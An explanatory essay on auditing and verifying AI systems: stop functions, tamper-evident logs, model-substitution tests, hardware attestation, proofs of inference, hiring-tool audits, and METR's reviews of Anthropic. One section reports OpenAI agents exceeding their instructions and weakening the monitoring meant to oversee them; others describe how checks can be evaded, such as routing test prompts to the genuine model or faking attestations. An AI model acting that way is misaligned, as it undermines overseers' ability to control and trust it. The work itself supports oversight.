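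EU rules that have applied since 2018 explicitly require firms that trade by algorithm to have a stop function, which can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone who can operate the stop function, or have access to it themselves. The firm must test its emergency arrangements every year and be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

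These rules are more specific than Article 14, which requires a stop button or similar procedure but doesn't say who should be able to use it or how often they should practise. An inspector can check compliance by asking a firm to cancel all the orders in a test environment and timing how long it takes. The duty to trace each order would also suit a company that runs many AI agents, since staff can't stop the right agent if they don't know which one is acting.

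Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, however. When Knight's system finally stopped, the firm held billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy, and their price could still fall. Its safe state therefore required a plan for selling those shares as well as a way to stop buying more. Automatic limits sometimes block a large order that a customer wants, but for a broker that drawback is small compared with the risk of losing $460 million in one morning.

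### The cases OpenAI disclosed

In 2026, OpenAI published accounts of its own AI agents exceeding their instructions and, in some cases, weakening the monitoring meant to oversee them. Other companies can learn from such accounts about failures they haven't yet seen, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them when many companies would not.

But OpenAI decides which incidents to publish and how much detail to give. If it raised its threshold for reporting an incident, the number of published cases could fall even if its agents behaved no better. Readers can't calculate how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks they carried out. The accounts also can't include incidents that nobody at the company noticed, which are more likely when an agent has interfered with the monitoring. Outsiders don't get the kind of material the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce, such as the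 targets set for the staff who supervised the agents.

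## Audits and technical checks by outsiders

Few outsiders can get a court order for a company's records, as the patients suing UnitedHealth did. Most have to work with whatever access a company or a law gives them. Suppose a university hospital wants to check the provider's claims about the invented clinic's bleed detector. It could ask four questions, and each requires different access:

| Question | Access it needs | What the hospital might do |
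|---|---|---|
| What do the documents say? | Manuals, test reports, incident records, logs | Check whether the advertised 95% comes from scanners like the clinic's |
| How does the system behave? | Permission to send it inputs and see the outputs | Run it on scans with known diagnoses |
| What happens inside it? | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its intermediate calculations | Find out whether it reacts to the blood or to a label the scanner prints |
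| Is the system in use the one that was tested? | Evidence from the running system | Check that an update has not replaced the tested model |

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. If the detector finds 95% of bleeds in the hospital's test in March and the provider changes the model in April, the test result is still correct for the old model, but the clinic no longer uses that model.

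### What an auditor can learn from queries

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the ability to query the system, which researchers call black-box access. Queries give auditors evidence about the actual system, even if they don't know how it works.

For a claim like the provider's 95%, queries are enough. If the hospital tests n scans that contain a bleed and the tool finds a share p of them, the margin of error is about

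1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a test on 100 bleeds gives a result of 95%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and with 400 bleeds it is about 2. The provider doesn't have to reveal any secrets for this test.

Queries are much worse at finding rare faults. If the tool fails on one scan in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random scans has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who has the model's weights can search for faults directly, by calculating which changes to an input would push the output towards an error. She can also retrain the model briefly to see whether dangerous abilities suppressed by safety training come back.

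Auditors who can only send queries also cannot study a system's parts separately. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, these auditors may not know whether the model declined or a separate filter stopped it. The difference matters if an attacker can get around the filter. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, code and the company's own test results, which would help them decide where to look for problems.

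More access does not guarantee a clearer answer, because methods for interpreting a large model's weights are still immature. Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors state what access they had, which takes almost no effort. Without that statement, a reader cannot tell whether auditors who reported no serious problems had spent a week querying the model or a month working inside the company.

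### Logs that reveal tampering

Many audits depend on logs, which a company could edit before the auditor arrives. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, but doesn't explicitly require that tampering with the logs be detectable.

The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging under the Act and belongs to the same series as the draft on human oversight. The international standards project ISO/IEC 24970 describes what an AI system's logging should be able to do and how to structure the records, for use alongside risk management. Following ISO/IEC 24970 would count as evidence of compliance with the Act only if the EU listed a European version.

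A company can make a log tamper-evident with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that changes completely if the data change at all:

1. The system writes a log entry, such as "radiologist deleted mark, 14:02".
2. It calculates a hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If eᵢ is the entry and H the hash function, then hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).
3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the company, who stores it with the date.
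4. An auditor later recalculates the chain and compares the result with the stored hash.

If someone alters entry 500 of 10,000, every later hash changes. The third step is essential, because a company that held all the hashes could alter an entry and recalculate the rest. Arranging the hashes in a tree instead of a chain (a Merkle tree) also lets the company prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million by revealing about 20 hashes, while keeping the other entries confidential.

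This protection adds little computing time. In a 2025 test of AuditableLLM, which keeps a chained record of changes to a language model during training, logging slowed each step by 3.4 milliseconds, or 5.7%. The overhead for logging a finished system's decisions could differ, but the hashing itself takes very little computing power.

Sealing a log with cryptographic hashes lets auditors check that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that its entries are accurate or complete. If a clinic's software never records how long a radiologist looked at a scan, for example, auditors cannot recover that from the hashes.

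### Testing which model a service runs

A company that uses a language model over the internet usually cannot see which model answers. The service might substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker might alter the replies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) warns that the output alone is not a reliable way to detect either, even when the replies are good.

Statistical tests can still detect many substitutions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed one that compares a service's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends the same prompts to both and measures how similar the replies are, for example by counting how often two replies have the same word in the same position. Let A be the average similarity between two replies from the service, B the average between two from the trusted copy, and C the average between one from each. The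 test calculates

A + B − 2C.

If both sources run the same model with the same settings, the result should be close to zero. To decide how far from zero is suspicious, the tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and sees how large the result gets by chance.

The test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time, using an average of ten replies per prompt. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. These differences don't prove fraud, since a service may compress a model to save memory or have a bug in its settings, but customers would presumably want to know about either.

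Testing can be even cheaper if the service reveals the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Chauvin and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could use these probabilities to detect very small changes to a model from one word of output per query, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

The first kind of test requires a trusted copy of the model, so it works best for models with public weights. For a closed model, an outsider can only compare the service's replies with ones she collected earlier. A dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. If a service uses the cheaper model for only a tenth of its replies, the average difference is a tenth as large as it would be with full substitution, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect it.

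### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation avoids guessing from outputs by having the chip report which software it is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software, which can include the model's weights.
3. The chip signs this hash with its key.
4. A customer or auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hash with that of the version the auditors tested.
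5. If everything matches, the customer sends data in encrypted form that only this server can read.

Anthropic has described using such servers to protect customers' data and its own model weights. Attestation reduces performance only slightly. Chrapek and colleagues found in 2025 that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, reduced throughput by 4 to 8%, and by less for larger workloads.

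Attestation is weak against attackers with physical access to the servers. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, the H100's stated protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected servers and fake attestations, including for Nvidia's chips. A customer worried about outside hackers may accept this risk, because a hacker would have to get into the data centre. An auditor has more reason to worry, since the company under audit often controls the building. Housing the servers with an independent operator would help, but it costs more and requires trusting the operator.

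### Proving that a model produced a reply

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a customer verify a model's reply without trusting the chip. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt, the provider produces a proof that the committed weights generated that reply from that prompt. The customer checks the proof with a short calculation. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the customer learns nothing else about the weights, so the provider can keep them secret.

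Until recently this was hopelessly slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) cites research from 2024 to show that such proofs took thousands of times longer than simply running the model. In November 2026, Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, a prototype that they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its costs:

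| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once per roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 72 times the GPU time of ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Sending the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |

A 72-fold overhead rules out proving every reply for most businesses. A provider could instead prove a random sample, as long as the customer reveals its choices only after the replies are sent. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the GPU time. If the provider had used a different model for 1% of its replies, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. At one check per 1,000 replies, reaching 300 checks would take 300,000 replies, so sampling suits large customers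 or groups of customers better than a small clinic.

Another approach is to check only part of each calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) has the provider commit to the intermediate results in a Merkle tree, then reveal randomly chosen ones for checking. This greatly reduces proving time, which had been minutes, but gives less certainty than a full proof. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) takes on the harder task of proving a language model's entire calculation.

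Published speeds are hard to compare. noze cites one company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a Google model, and an academic result of 150 seconds per token for a smaller model on a single processor core. The hardware and conditions differed. Outsiders could not rerun the company's test, but they can rerun FlashProve because its code is public. Its developers don't promise that the mathematical paper, the computer-checked protocol and the running code match exactly, so someone has to check that by hand.

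A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is any good. It links a reply to a model, and the auditor has to check that the model she tested has the same commitment. That link may be the most useful thing cryptography can add to an audit, since systems change so often. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants considered proving which version is running both feasible and commercially attractive. Developers also want such proofs to detect tampering by insiders, so the same proofs would serve both security and outside verification.

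| Check | What it can establish | Recent measured cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody changed the entries after sealing | 5.7% slowdown in one test | Missing or false entries |
| Statistical test | Replies resemble those of the named model | Ten replies per prompt, or far less with probabilities | Partial substitution, recognisable test prompts |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded the approved software | 4–8% lower throughput | Physical attacks |
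| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced the reply | About 72 times the GPU time | Whether the model is accurate or safe |

None of these checks would show whether the radiologist is paying attention. To find that out, an auditor would need the results of a planted-error test or permission to run one.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring algorithms since 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that the tool will be used.

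The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate.

The ratio is easy to check, but the law sets no minimum for it. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The audit doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people or whether recruiters corrected its mistakes.

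In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. The city's rules define this narrowly, for example as relying on the tool's score alone or giving it more weight than any other factor. An employer can decide that its recruiters have enough influence to put the tool outside the law, and it doesn't have to publish this decision. If the documents are missing, an outsider therefore can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

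The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

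The small number of complaints is unsurprising, since a rejected candidate may not know that an algorithm was involved. A public register of the tools employers use, including those they consider exempt, would make it possible to count the missing audits. The law's problems mostly show that an audit requirement needs an enforcer who can find out which employers it covers, not that bias audits are useless.

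### Self-assessment under the AI Act

Most providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will be able to assess their own compliance and put their systems on sale without an outsider's approval. For Annex III systems other than biometric ones, Article 43 of the AI Act prescribes a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

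The rules for biometric systems are stricter. A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent EU specifications. Otherwise the assessment must be done by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. For biometric systems used by police or immigration authorities, a public supervisory authority does the assessment instead. Products in the main part of Annex I are assessed under their own product laws. The bleed detector would probably need a notified body because EU medical-device law requires one for most diagnostic software.

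An algorithm that helps decide who gets a job could reach the market without any outside assessment, although a wrong score could deprive someone of a livelihood. The argument for this arrangement is that notified bodies have little experience with such systems and could become a bottleneck. Public authorities can investigate after a system goes on sale. The Act entitles them to the provider's documentation and, where relevant, the training and test data. They can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

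This gradual approach to access is sensible, but it works only if authorities open investigations. New York's experience suggests they shouldn't wait for complaints. The Act's requirements for these systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there are no results to judge yet.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a reviewer's conclusions can depend on access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several of these reviews. They cover catastrophic risks rather than everyday errors, but the problem of checking a company's claims is the same.

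In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report didn't support it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Outsiders can therefore find a weak argument by reading documents carefully, but they may need tests to find out whether its conclusion is still right.

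In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of the models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

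METR's reviewers had seen Anthropic's internal report, which included examples that the public version left out. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring, with no way to discover this.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal report and did not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions in response to the company's comments. This is good evidence about one review, but readers would never learn of a vetoed review unless the agreement allowed the auditor to disclose the veto.

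### More access and more secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR published the first results in two documents on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

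The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the cuts, and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

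METR's earlier pilot, by contrast, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. One possible reason for the difference is that an auditor with more access relies more on secret information. Deep access lets METR check Anthropic's claims for itself, but the public then has to trust METR.

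METR had access inside Anthropic, but it says that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remained uncertain. A second evaluator with the same access could show how much METR's conclusion depended on its own judgement. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, so such comparisons may be possible if their work overlaps.

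### The White House Accord

Other leading companies have also promised outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Its commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed on dates for these commitments.

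By 31 December 2026, each company is supposed to have chosen an outside auditor, set up an internal team to oversee the safety of its models, and published a plan with dates for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have set minimum standards for those controls. It also aims to have independent board members meet by then to check whether it is keeping its promises.

The companies' commitments set a December deadline for hiring an auditor but no deadline for completing the audit. They also don't specify how independent the auditor must be, what it may see or whether it must publish anything. A company could meet the deadline by giving an evaluator months of access to its staff and models, or by hiring a consultancy to read its safety policy.

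It is also a little odd that the auditors arrive a month before the companies have to set minimum standards for their controls. An early auditor could help a company choose good standards, but would then be checking standards it had helped to write. The companies could make the commitment testable by publishing each auditor's terms, including its access, its deadline and who can remove material from its report.

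### Companies' objections to outside access

Companies have real reasons to limit what auditors see. Anthropic says some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Someone who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Under European case law, a company can't decide for itself that trade secrets prevent it from explaining an automated decision to the person affected, but this doesn't give auditors a general right to look inside a model.

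Supervised access addresses much of this objection. An auditor can study the weights without having a copy, either by working in a secure room on the company's own computers or by writing a test that the company runs on its servers, so that only the results leave the building. Casper and colleagues recommend combining these technical and physical safeguards with legal ones, such as confidentiality agreements. Supervised access protects the company's secrets better than sending out files, but it also lets the company see what the auditor is testing, so the auditor should use an ordinary customer account for surprise tests.

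Supervision cannot keep everything an auditor learns confidential, because people remember what they read. A company may therefore reasonably refuse to admit an auditor who plans to join a competitor next year. It has a weaker case for stopping an auditor from disclosing that evidence was withheld, since this is important to readers of the audit and reveals little to competitors.

Small providers can fairly object to the cost of audits. A hospital can test a bleed detector on old scans quite cheaply, but few startups could afford to host auditors for months. How much access auditors get should therefore depend on the possible harm. Technical checks also vary so much in cost that expense may justify refusing to prove every reply, but not refusing a request for sealed logs.

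Audits can also delay a release, and the company may have replaced the model by the time a long audit ends. An auditor who works continuously inside the company can start before a model is finished and examine each change as it happens. The provider can publish a hash of the audited version so that customers know when the result no longer applies. For small updates, the provider could repeat only the tests that the change might affect. Some delay will remain, but beating a rival is not a good reason to release a dangerous model early.

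### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This is a useful minimum, but other ties can matter too.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

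METR has publicly criticized Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't just tell the company what it wants to hear. It exposed a miscounted survey answer, called a major report inadequate and suggested that Anthropic might have missed its own warning threshold. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, and outsiders can't fully check whether it should have. Either way, SE Gyges is right about the limits of an invited evaluator's authority. Such an evaluator can embarrass the company but can't stop a release, and it needs the company's goodwill to be invited back.

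The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

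The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered by itself. AI companies also have fewer qualified auditors to choose from, and nobody can measure the risk from a model as directly as the smoke from a chimney. Most of the arrangement would still work for AI. The companies that signed the accord could pay into a common fund, have someone else assign the auditors, and let a second team repeat a random sample of the tests. Repeating tests would be easier for AI than for factories, because the second team could run the same test on a stored model, while the smoke measured in the first test would be gone.
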